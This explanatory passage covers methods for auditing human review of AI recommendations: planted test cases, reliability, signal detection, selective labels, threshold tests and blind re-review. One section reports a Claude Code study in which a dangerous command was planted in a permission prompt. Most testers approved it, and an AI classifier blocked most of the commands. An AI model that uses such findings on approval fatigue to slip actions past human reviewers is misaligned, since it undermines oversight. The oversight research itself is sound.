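Many organisations could more easily assign cases at random among reviewers in the same office. This shows how those reviewers differ, as it does for immigration judges in New York. It is not enough by itself to compare sites, because judges in New York and Atlanta still draw their cases from different pools.

A reviewer who moves from one site to another can link the two. Suppose the retail chain's Leeds and Bristol offices both assign applications to their managers at random, and a manager, Asha, transfers from Leeds to Bristol.

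| | Leeds | Bristol | Leeds minus Bristol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' override rate | 16% | 4% | 12 points |
| Asha's override rate | 12% | 6% | 6 points |
| Colleagues minus Asha | +4 points | −2 points | 6 points |

If Asha's habits stayed the same, her six-point fall comes from the different applications and working conditions. The other six points of the gap come from the staff, since Leeds managers override more than she does and Bristol managers override less.

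The condition in this argument may not hold. Asha may copy her new colleagues, in which case some of the fall in her approval rate reflects Bristol's habits and the calculation understates the difference between the two staffs. She may also have moved because she disliked how Leeds handled applications. The chain could avoid this second problem by choosing people at random for temporary exchanges, but they might still copy their new colleagues.

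The subtraction also assumes that the gap between two reviewers is the same size at every site. If two reviewers have the same false override rate but catch 80% and 40% of the tool's errors, their approval rates will differ by eight points where the tool is wrong in 20% of cases, but by only two points where it is wrong in 5%. With one mover and a few hundred files, chance adds much more uncertainty. Movers are most useful when there are many of them and they move in both directions.

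### The same written cases for everyone

An auditor can remove case differences by giving reviewers at every site the same files with the same recommendations. If experts have settled the right answers beforehand and some of the recommendations are wrong, the auditor can measure how often reviewers at each site catch the wrong recommendations and how often they override the correct ones.

In a German trial reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people to classify the same 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers call the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. They heard the recordings in four blocks of ten, and half the recordings in each block were abnormal. The researchers told them that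 the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

Half the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The others had to give their own answer first and could revise it after seeing the recommendation. This technique, called *cognitive forcing*, is meant to keep people thinking for themselves.

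Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every correct answer was an override and 58% is also the catch rate. The cognitive forcing group gave a first answer before seeing the AI's recommendation, and these first answers did not become significantly less accurate from block to block. It is therefore unlikely that the recordings got harder, which suggests that the bad recommendations caused the drop.

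Cognitive forcing did not help participants catch errors. In the last block, the group that answered first caught 52% of the errors, and the other group caught 65%. With 24 people in each group, the 95% interval for this difference is about −2 to +27 points, so the result is weak evidence that the technique does harm. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the system's decline unprompted, and 37.5% mentioned it when the researchers asked about changes.

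Participants also varied widely on identical cases. Their scores in the last block had a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, while chance alone would give about 16 with ten recordings each. Two hospitals with the same patients could have considerably different override rates if they employed different people from this group.

The trial randomized the timing of the recommendation, not the hospital, so it does not compare sites. The blocks always came in the same order, and the drop to zero was far more abrupt than most real failures. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording as an extra sign that something was wrong, so that block's result reflects both changes.

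Trials with large language models use written cases similarly. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training each judged six short case descriptions. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial that compared the effects of erroneous and error-free advice on doctors from several institutions in Pakistan. An auditor could use the same format to compare institutions.

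Reviewers who know they are being tested will probably read more carefully than they do on a busy afternoon. A shared set of written cases therefore measures what reviewers can do, and reviewers at a site where everyone passes may still approve every AI recommendation in their daily work.

### Anthropic's planted commands

A *planted test case* is a case with a known right answer that the auditor puts among the reviewers' other work. The auditor records what reviewers decide when they don't know which case is the test.

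Anthropic used this method in the experiment it published in August 2026 with its decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous could run, because only the text on the screen had changed.

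The testers rejected the command in 143 of 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. Auto mode, in which an AI classifier makes the decision, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed only six that testers had rejected.

Testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic does not report whether it randomized how late the command appeared. If it did not, testers with long sessions may have differed from the others in ways besides fatigue.

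Because of that decline, two companies can have different catch rates even if their users behave exactly like these testers. If an auditor plants 80% of the commands early at the first company and 80% of them late at the second, the catch rates will be 14.6% and 7.4%. To avoid this, the auditor should plant the commands after the same number of prompts at both, or choose the position at random and report early and late results separately.

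The experiment is good evidence that people can approve an obviously dangerous command, but it does not establish how often Claude Code's customers do. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than a developer whose company would suffer the damage. Anthropic also ran the study itself, in support of a product change, and did not compare sites. It does not report the testers' false override rate, which is needed to interpret a high catch rate because someone who rejects everything would catch every dangerous command. This matters little for the testers' catch rate of 13.6%, but it would matter if an audit found a site with a catch rate of 95%.

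### Reviewers who have used the tool for longer

Reviewers also change over months of use, which can make two sites look different on identical cases. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, split the effect of giving someone an algorithm's advice into two parts:

overall effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The *immediate effect* is the difference in accuracy between reviewers getting advice for the first time and reviewers who have never had it. The *habituation effect* is the difference between reviewers who have had advice all along and reviewers getting it for the first time. Suppose reviewers decide 85% of cases correctly without a tool, 92% on their first day with it and 88% after a year. The immediate effect is +7 points, the habituation effect is −4 and the overall effect is +3. If Leeds has used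 the tool for a year and Bristol started yesterday, Leeds will score four points lower than Bristol on a shared set of cases, even though Bristol's reviewers will do no better than Leeds's once they have also used it for a year.

Wang and Baiocchi found that only 51 of 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance dealt with changes in reviewers' behavior from using the tool. One common design shows the same reviewer advice on some cases and hides it on others, chosen at random. Randomization alone doesn't make this comparison fair, because the tool has already changed the reviewer's habits, even on cases without advice. They show that the estimated effect of the advice is biased if reviewers become more trusting, grow tired of alerts or gradually learn when the tool is reliable.

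Their alternative randomizes reviewers, so that some always have the tool, some never do, and others start or stop using it at staggered times. Head office could use part of this design by drawing lots within each office to decide who starts using a new tool in January, March or May, then giving everyone the same cases in June. That would distinguish differences between offices from differences in experience with the tool. The framework assumes that the algorithm stays the same throughout, which is seldom true of current AI products.

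### Test images at airport security

Airport security has the longest record with planted cases, though screeners look for objects in X-ray images rather than review recommendations. Schwaninger and Wales trace the principle of planting cases to the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who discussed it in 1964 for radar monitoring and industrial inspection. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes software that inserts fake weapons into images of passengers' bags. The software stored each screener's responses, which the US Federal Aviation Administration could use to judge airport security teams.

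Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed almost 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The software added a fake item to 2.9% of bags. The researchers wanted to know how many tests it takes before a screener's score reflects skill more than luck. They measured this by *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has

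new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. 400 images would give 0.9 by the formula, a level that testing experts prefer when a score has consequences for an individual.

The tests became less informative over time. As the average detection rate rose above 90%, screeners' scores bunched near the top, and the number of images required for a reliability of 0.7 increased from 93 in the first half-year to 189 in the last. Screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images. Similarly, an audit of overrides cannot distinguish a good site from a mediocre one using planted errors that almost everyone catches.

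Scores on the fake images predicted performance on real objects. Buser and colleagues compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners detected the items in 79% of the tests. A screener who scored one standard deviation higher on the fake images had about 1.5 times the odds of detecting a real item. But detection rates were higher for fake images than for real items, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener finds 90% of weapons. The researchers also had no usable count of false alarms from the software, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score.

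Local case mix can affect even these tests. The software projects the fake weapon onto whatever bag is passing through the machine, so screeners get harder tests at airports where bags are more cluttered. Some systems avoid this by showing complete pre-recorded bags, which can be identical at every airport. These systems can also include harmless bags to measure false alarms. The benefits agency could do the equivalent by planting whole fictional claims instead of reversing the recommendation on claims that each office already has.

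Identical tests are of little use for comparing sites if the weakest sites can leave out their results. GAO's *Aviation Security* reports that US airport screeners who fall below a secret monthly target on the fake images need extra training. But GAO found in 2016 that the national data were incomplete and unreliable because some airports had not reported their results. According to GAO, the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, issued new procedures for submitting the data that October.

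### How many planted cases does a site need?

To compare catch rates of p1 and p2 at two sites, an auditor needs roughly

cases per site = 7.85 × (p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)) ÷ (p1 − p2)²

The 7.85 reflects two conventional choices, a 5% risk of reporting a difference that does not exist and an 80% chance of detecting one that does. For catch rates of 80% and 60%, the audit needs about 80 wrong recommendations at each site (7.85 × 0.40 ÷ 0.04).

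| Catch rates at the two sites | Planted errors per site |
|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 20 |
| 80% and 60% | 80 |
| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |

A rate near 60% is plausible for skilled people. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced doctors failed to overrule wrong advice on 33% to 48% of mammograms, so they caught 52% to 67% of the errors. That study involved a much older kind of software.

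The figure of 80 assumes that each decision is independent, which is true if 80 reviewers get one planted case each. If a site has 20 reviewers, and decisions by the same person have a correlation of 0.05, it needs about 95 cases. At a correlation of 0.2, it needs 320. With only four reviewers and a correlation of 0.05, no number of cases is enough for a general conclusion about the site, because the effective number of independent decisions approaches 80 but never reaches it. Head office can still learn how those four people perform.

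Measuring false overrides takes more cases. An auditor needs about 430 correct recommendations per site to distinguish a 5% rate from a 10% rate, and will usually want to take these from a shared written set instead of adding that many tests to the ordinary work.

York reviews 2,000 claims a month. If the agency planted errors as often as the European airport did, in 2.9% of cases, it would have 80 planted errors after about six weeks. At a rate of one in a thousand, reaching 80 would take more than three years.

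### Realism and staff who recognise the test

In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 fake images from their own airport. They judged 34% to contain a visible flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the software had put the weapon among loose items in a tray, but 8% when the weapon was in a bag. Two airports could therefore use the same software and weapons but have tests that differ greatly in realism, if passengers at one leave more things loose in trays.

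Suppose reviewers at one office recognise 34% of planted cases as planted and always catch those, while they catch 60% of the rest. Their measured catch rate will be 74%. Reviewers at another office who recognise none of them will score 60%, although the two groups are equally good at finding real errors. Before the audit, an auditor can check whether planted cases are recognisable by mixing them with ordinary ones and asking a few experienced reviewers to pick out the fakes. Past errors with the names and dates changed are usually harder to spot than invented ones. It also helps to run the test at all sites in the same week, before colleagues can warn each other.

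Test cases can change reviewers' behaviour even when nobody recognises them as tests. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* examines whether planted targets with immediate feedback make people better at finding rare targets. Airports plant targets partly for this reason. A site that gets more tests, or gets feedback on them, may therefore become more careful than the site it is compared with, so the auditor should use the same test frequency and feedback at both.

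### When someone acts on a planted error

If a manager approves a planted rejection, a real applicant could lose an interview. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose a procedure for planting mistakes in AI advice in which investigators assess the risk of harm before they run a test. Unannounced tests during ordinary work are the most realistic, but tests in a separate training environment are the safest. Hunter and colleagues recommend choosing between the two based on how confident investigators are that they can stop a mistake before it causes harm.

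In a hypothetical example from Hunter and colleagues, an AI system drafts doctors' replies to patients and adds a small but important medical error to one email in a thousand. The software stops the doctor from sending that email. Doctors can suspend the tests if an email is urgent. For nuclear command and control, Hunter and colleagues would allow no live tests, because misleading the operator is always too dangerous. The paper is a proposal and contains no results from real drills.

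At airports, the system reveals that a weapon is fake once a screener flags it, and the screener then has to inspect the same bag again without it. The benefits agency could plant fictional claims, so that no real person is left waiting for a decision, and block any resulting payment or rejection. It should also remove these claims from the log before anyone calculates override rates or uses the log to retrain the tool, because the tool might otherwise learn from the planted mistakes.

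The tests can also harm staff. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may become anxious if they expect a trick at any moment, may start rejecting good advice, or may turn to AI systems that their employer doesn't monitor. They suggest debriefing staff after each test and responding mildly to a first failure.

In the mystery shopping exercises that the ICO suggests, testers supply the misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". This could mean testing whether a reviewer who rightly disagrees will stand by her decision, which is a different skill from noticing an error. The ICO does not specify a number of tests, a pass mark or a comparison between sites. In the opinion piece *A human in the loop is not a control*, the business adviser Neely (2026) goes further, arguing that executives should not claim to have human oversight unless they have seeded known errors and measured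 how many their reviewers catch.

### Local knowledge that shared cases leave out

A case that every site can review has to make sense without local knowledge. Suppose Hull's reviewers catch 80% of the errors in their own claims, but a quarter of those catches depend on knowing which local landlords issue false tenancy papers. On fictional claims from elsewhere, they would catch 60%. In an audit with 80 planted cases, they would probably score lower than York's reviewers, who rely on the file alone and catch 80% of errors in both their own claims and the fictional ones.

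The finding would be correct for the shared claims but wrong as a judgment of how well Hull serves its claimants. The heart-sound trial had the same limitation, because participants could not examine the patient or check other measurements, which they would do on a ward.

An auditor can reduce the problem by adding a second set of planted cases at each site, built from that site's own past errors. If Hull does badly on the shared set and well on the local one, its reviewers are probably using knowledge that York's don't need. If Hull does badly on both, a difference in local knowledge is unlikely to explain its results. Scores on the local sets can't be used to rank the offices, because the sets contain different cases and Hull's past errors may be easier to spot.

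## Does more overriding on comparable cases mean better review?

Suppose the benefits agency's offices in Norwich and Ipswich draw claims at random from the same queue, so case mix can't explain any difference between them. The tool is wrong on 12% of the claims, and both offices override about 14% of its recommendations. An auditor who compared only the override rates would see no meaningful difference between the offices.

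| Per 1,000 claims | Norwich | Ipswich |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 80% | 30% |
| False override rate | 5% | 11.8% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 96 | 36 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 24 | 84 |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 44 | 104 |
| All overrides | 140 | 140 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 68 | 188 |

The tool alone would decide 120 claims wrongly. If every claim is either granted or refused, Norwich's reviewers reduce that number to 68, while Ipswich's raise it to 188. Review then reduces errors only when more than half of the overrides are right, and that share is 69% in Norwich and 26% in Ipswich.

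### Skill and readiness to override

Psychologists use *signal detection theory* to study how people pick out a signal from noise. It separates two reasons why reviewers override, their skill at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones and how much suspicion they need before they act.

In the simplest version, every recommendation gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it looks. Impressions of correct recommendations follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Impressions of wrong ones follow the same curve, shifted upwards by a distance d. The reviewer overrides whenever the impression exceeds a threshold t, so

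false override rate = chance that a standard bell curve exceeds t

catch rate = chance that a standard bell curve exceeds t − d

Here d measures skill, and a lower threshold t means a greater readiness to override. Norwich's two rates give d = 2.49 and t = 1.64, and Ipswich's give d = 0.66 and t = 1.19. Ipswich's reviewers are much less skilled and need less suspicion to override. However, the comparison of readiness depends on how the threshold is measured. Some analysts measure it from the midpoint between the two curves, and on that measure Ipswich's reviewers are more reluctant to override.

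If Norwich's reviewers kept their skill and changed only their threshold, their results would change as follows.

| Threshold | Catch rate | False override rate | Override rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 49% | 0.6% | 6.5% | 66 |
| 2.0 | 69% | 2.3% | 10.2% | 58 |
| 1.64 (current) | 80% | 5% | 14% | 68 |
| 1.0 | 93% | 16% | 25% | 148 |

More overriding improves review up to a point, then makes it worse. That point depends on how bad the agency considers a missed error compared with a false override. If it considers a missed error five times as bad, the current threshold is the best of the four. Head office can change the threshold by issuing an instruction, but it can't change reviewers' skill that way.

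Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory to how people overseeing AI systems spot inaccurate or unfair outputs. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. The information they received beforehand and the display design both significantly affected how well they detected errors. Skill in this sense depends partly on the workplace, so a low d in Ipswich could come from a poor screen layout.

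Economists have faced the same problem with doctors. In *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) object to the standard assumption that people who decide similar cases differently have different preferences but equal skill, and they allow both to vary. Their method relies on patients being assigned to radiologists roughly at random, so that each radiologist sees about the same share of sick patients. If radiologists differed only in their thresholds for diagnosing pneumonia, those who diagnosed it more often would miss fewer cases. If they miss more cases instead, radiologists must differ in skill. Chan and colleagues attribute a large part of the variation between radiologists to skill.

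Suppose Ipswich's managers tell staff to be more sceptical, and the override rate rises to 20%. If reviewers were no more skilled than before, they would catch 47 of the 120 errors and miss 73. Norwich, with a lower override rate, misses a third as many. Ipswich's reviewers would also overturn about 153 correct recommendations, so wrong decisions would rise from 188 to 226. But the auditor can see this only by finding out which approved recommendations were wrong.

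### Did probation officers' overrides improve prediction?

The best large-scale evidence on whether overrides are right comes from US federal probation, where officers can override a points-based risk score. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) followed 259,571 people for two years after their first assessment and recorded who was rearrested. Officers had overridden the score for 27,480 of them, and about 99% of these overrides raised the risk level.

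The researchers measured accuracy by the *AUC* (area under the curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person who was rearrested had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who wasn't, counting ties as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Type of override | People | AUC of the original level | AUC after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence policy | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
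| Other policy | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

The sex offence policy did the most damage because it moved 93% of the people it affected to the highest level. Before the override, the score separated a group with a 6.5% rearrest rate from one with a 25% rate, but afterwards nearly all of these people had the same label.

The fall for discretionary overrides is smaller but is better evidence about officers' own judgment. But these figures compare overridden people only with each other. If officers had raised everyone by exactly one level, the ranking and the AUC would have stayed the same whether or not the increase was justified.

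In a second analysis, Cohen and colleagues matched people with overrides to people without them who had similar scores, backgrounds and districts. At the same final risk level, people with a discretionary override had about half the odds of rearrest. Officers had placed them among people who were, on average, more likely to be rearrested.

One objection is that closer supervision may have prevented crimes, making correct overrides look wrong. Cohen and colleagues reply that 15.0% of the overridden group were rearrested whether they are sorted by original or adjusted level. This doesn't answer the objection, because sorting the same people differently can't change the total. A better reason to doubt the objection is that, in the 2016 study of the same system, people with overrides were rearrested about as often as others with the same original level. Supervision could explain that only if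 it cancelled the extra risk almost exactly.

Officers also care about things other than rearrest. An override that reflects the extra work of electronic monitoring can be sensible even if it makes the prediction less accurate. But over half of the reasons for discretionary overrides concerned things that the score already measured, such as substance abuse, so officers often counted the same fact twice.

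The result does not depend entirely on officers raising risk levels. In a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues cite, 144 of 237 overrides lowered the risk level, and prediction still got worse. Cohen and colleagues warn against banning overrides, because officers might then manipulate the scores. They did not calculate an ideal override rate, and the only benchmarks they found were suggested rates of 2% to 10% for risk tools, so a district with a rate of 12% might have careless officers or a badly fitting score.

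### How often are doctors right to override an alert?

Hospital researchers usually judge overrides by reading patients' records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies of medication alerts. In the 15 studies with a figure in the review's table, raters judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate.

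A high override rate can accompany good or bad review. In one intensive care study, doctors overrode 93% of dose alerts, and raters considered 88.8% of those overrides appropriate. In another study, doctors overrode 78.2% of alerts about patients' kidney function, but only 29.4% of those overrides were appropriate. The first hospital mainly needed better alerts, while the second had reason to worry about its prescribing.

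Part of the range may come from the raters. For drug interaction alerts, raters in one intensive care study judged none of the overrides appropriate, while raters in another study judged 84% appropriate. Each research team set its own criteria, drawing on guidelines and clinical experience. Raters using the same criteria agreed closely, with a *kappa* of 0.79 to 0.97 (0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but two teams could still have judged the same override differently.

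These studies also provide little evidence about the alerts that doctors followed. If a doctor overrides only the most absurd alerts, all her overrides will be appropriate, even if she follows many other bad alerts. The share of overrides that are appropriate also depends on case mix, as it did for the identical reviewers in York and Hull.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The EU institutions' data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), describes human oversight as effective when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm. An auditor could apply this definition by waiting to see how the cases turn out, but many outcomes will be missing.

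The problem is called *selective labels*: the decision under review determines whether anyone can learn if it was right. For example, a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) explains.

Suppose the retail chain's tool recommends rejecting 100 applicants in Leeds and 100 in Bristol, and 20 in each group would do the job well. Leeds managers overturn 15 of the rejections and hire those people, and nine succeed. Bristol managers overturn three, and all three hires succeed. Head office sees a success rate of 60% in Leeds and 100% in Bristol. It doesn't see that Leeds turned away 11 good applicants and Bristol 17, because nobody hired them.

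Overrides in the other direction leave even less evidence. If a manager rejects someone the tool recommended for an interview, no later event can show that she was wrong.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information when cases are assigned to decision-makers at random. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes a method called *contraction*, which earlier studies used for bail. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 reoffend, and a strict judge releases 70 of 100, of whom 12 reoffend. The researcher has an algorithm pick the 20 riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 and treats them as detained. If 10 of those 20 reoffended, the remaining 70 include eight reoffenders, compared with 12 among the strict judge's 70, so the algorithm does better at the same release rate. The method doesn't need outcomes for people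 whom both judges would have detained.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed related tools to test whether judges' overrides of an algorithm's bail recommendations make decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they report that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than random. The other 10% were both more accurate and fairer than the algorithm. A court that discouraged all overrides would lose the benefit of those judges' knowledge.

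Without random assignment, the missing outcomes are harder to replace. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers cases where a judge sees information that nobody recorded. The analyst may then be able to estimate only a range of possible answers. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that the standard corrections often fail even when all the information is recorded. They propose using experts' consistency to fill in the missing outcomes. If experts reliably reject a certain kind of case, the analyst assumes that those cases would have turned out badly. This may be reasonable for training an algorithm, but in an audit of reviewers it would be circular, because it treats the reviewers' agreement as proof that they are right.

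Even a complete set of outcomes would not show whether each decision was sensible. An applicant with an excellent record may fail because of an illness that nobody could have predicted. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) points out that scoring decisions by their results leaves out what the decision-maker knew and wanted at the time.

### Why success rates mislead

Where outcomes are visible, an auditor might compare how often each site's overrides prove right. The economist Gary Becker proposed this kind of *outcome test* for discrimination in lending. If minority borrowers repay more often than white borrowers, the lender has probably held minority applicants to a higher standard.

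The test can fail because a success rate is an average over all the cases people acted on, while their standard shows only in the borderline ones. This problem is called *infra-marginality*. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2016) illustrates it with police searches. In its hypothetical example, white drivers have either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and Black drivers either a 1% or a 50% chance. Officers who search anyone with at least a 10% chance will find contraband in 75% of searches of white drivers and 50% of searches of Black drivers, although they apply the same standard to both.

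In an audit of overrides, the two sites correspond to the two groups of drivers. Suppose reviewers at both sites override a recommendation when they think it is more likely wrong than right. If doubtful recommendations are wrong 90% of the time at one site and 60% at the other, overrides will be correct at those same rates. The first site's reviewers will look more careful because its bad recommendations are easier to recognise.

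Looking at override rates and success rates together does not always help. Simoiu and colleagues construct two situations with identical search and success rates. In both, officers search one group more often and those searches succeed less often, which looks like discrimination against that group. That conclusion is right in the first situation, but in the second the other group faces the lower threshold for being searched.

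### The threshold test

Simoiu and colleagues' answer is to estimate the standard itself. Their *threshold test* assumes that every search happens in three steps.

1. The officer forms an estimate p of the chance that the driver has contraband. The values of p follow a curve that depends on the driver's race and the police department.
2. The officer searches if p is at least t, the threshold for that race in that department.
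3. A search finds contraband with probability p.

The search rate is then the share of the curve above t, and the success rate is the average value of p above t. Each combination of race and department has three unknowns (the curve's average, its spread and the threshold) but only two observed rates, so the researchers assume that the average and the spread each combine one effect for race with one for department. With four groups and 100 departments, this reduces 1,200 unknowns to 606, fewer than the 800 observed rates. The model also pulls estimates for small departments towards the average.

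They applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina.

| Drivers | Searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The success rates for white and Black drivers are close, but the estimated thresholds differ by a factor of two. In Raleigh, the outcome test would suggest bias against white drivers, because officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. The threshold test suggests the opposite, with estimated thresholds of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers. A plausible explanation is that officers more often saw suspected contraband in plain view when they stopped Black drivers, which made some of those searches likely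 to succeed.

To use the test on overrides, an auditor would replace departments with sites and races with kinds of case. The auditor would need at least three kinds of case and five sites for the observed rates to outnumber the unknowns, and would have to assume that reviewers at a site apply one threshold to each kind of case. Simoiu and colleagues found that random variation of up to five percentage points in the thresholds hardly affected their results. Systematic variation is a bigger problem. If officers search more readily at night and also stop more Black drivers then, the test will show a lower threshold for Black drivers even if the officers don't discriminate.

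The third step causes the most trouble in an audit of review quality, because it assumes that people judge the odds correctly. Ipswich's reviewers may believe that the recommendations they overturn are probably wrong, but only 26% of those recommendations are. If so, the reviewers lack skill in judging the cases, but an auditor using the model, which estimates readiness to override, would wrongly conclude that they are content to override on weak suspicion.

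The test is also hard to carry out. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) identifies the statistical knowledge required as a barrier for practitioners. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (2017) speeds up the computation, and *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) seeks a simpler method. None of their methods can reveal errors among approved recommendations if nobody checks those cases.

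### Re-reviewing a sample without seeing the decision

*Blind re-review* is the most direct way to find those errors. Experts decide a sample of past cases from the original files, without seeing the tool's recommendation, the reviewer's decision or the name of the site. The auditor then compares the experts' decisions with the tool's recommendations.

Suppose a site reviewed 1,000 cases, approved 900 recommendations and overrode 100. The auditor sends the experts 100 randomly chosen approvals and all 100 overrides, shuffled together. The experts conclude that the AI was wrong in 5 of the approvals and 70 of the overrides.

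| | Approved | Overridden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases at the site | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cases re-reviewed | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| AI wrong in the sample | 5 | 70 | 75 |
| AI wrong, scaled to the site | 45 | 70 | 115 |
| AI correct, scaled to the site | 855 | 30 | 885 |

Each sampled approval represents nine approvals, so the 5 errors in the sample count as 45. The catch rate is 70 ÷ 115, or 61%, and the false override rate is 30 ÷ 885, or 3.4%. An auditor who forgot the scaling would calculate a catch rate of 70 ÷ 75, or 93%, and miss the site's main weakness.

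The catch rate is less certain than it looks because it depends heavily on those 5 approvals. The 95% interval for 5 errors in 100 runs from about 1.6% to 11.3%, or between 15 and 102 missed errors at the site. The catch rate could then be from about 41% to 83%. Re-reading 400 approvals and finding 20 errors would narrow that range to about 50% to 72%. Extra effort should go into re-reading approvals rather than overrides.

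To compare sites, the auditor should sample the same kinds of case at each one and give all the files to the same experts. If a reviewer knew something that isn't in the file, such as what a claimant said on the telephone, blinded experts would count a justified override as a mistake. One solution is for the experts to record a blind answer first, then read the reviewer's reasons and record whether they would change their answer.

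### When the experts disagree

Blind re-review treats the experts' answer as the truth, but experts often disagree. *Interpretation of Thoracic Radiography Shows Large Discrepancies* compared how doctors with different qualifications read the same chest X-rays. Residents, both in radiology and in other specialties, suspected pneumonia in the right lung significantly more often than board-certified radiologists.

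The rule for combining opinions also matters. In *Clinical application of chest CT image screening combined with nanopore targeted sequencing*, three radiologists looked for tuberculosis on CT scans.

| Who flags the scan | Sick patients flagged | Healthy patients cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist with 8 years' experience | 73% | 82% |
| Radiologist with 15 years' experience | 69% | 74% |
| Radiologist with 22 years' experience | 84% | 63% |
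| Any of the three | 91% | 53% |
| At least two in agreement | 62% to 69% | 82% to 86% |

The most experienced radiologist missed the fewest sick patients but also raised the most false alarms. An audit with her as its only expert would find more errors in the tool than one that required two radiologists to agree, even with the same tool and reviewers.

Even rare mistakes by the experts can distort the estimated catch rate, because there are so many approvals. In the example with 1,000 cases, suppose the experts recognise every wrong recommendation but also mark 3% of the correct ones as wrong. They would count about 71 errors among the 900 approvals instead of 45, and the estimated catch rate would fall from 61% to 50%, while the false override rate would barely change.

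Two experts should therefore decide each file independently, with a third for disagreements. The auditor can also publish the results under two rules, one that counts a recommendation as wrong if either expert rejects it and one that requires both to reject it. If Norwich has the higher catch rate under both, the ranking doesn't depend on the rule. If the order changes, the experts disagree too much to rank the offices. For some cases, expert judgment is the best answer available. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026), a study of predicting neurological recovery, uses recorded outcomes for the certain cases and expert guesses for the uncertain ones, and evaluates the two groups separately. An audit could also report results separately for these two groups.

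### Comparing error rates instead of approval rates

Software companies have begun to make a similar case for judging AI systems by their errors. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) evaluate their own company's product, which uses large language models to help health insurers decide in advance whether to cover a treatment. The product recommends either approving the request or escalating it to a human reviewer.

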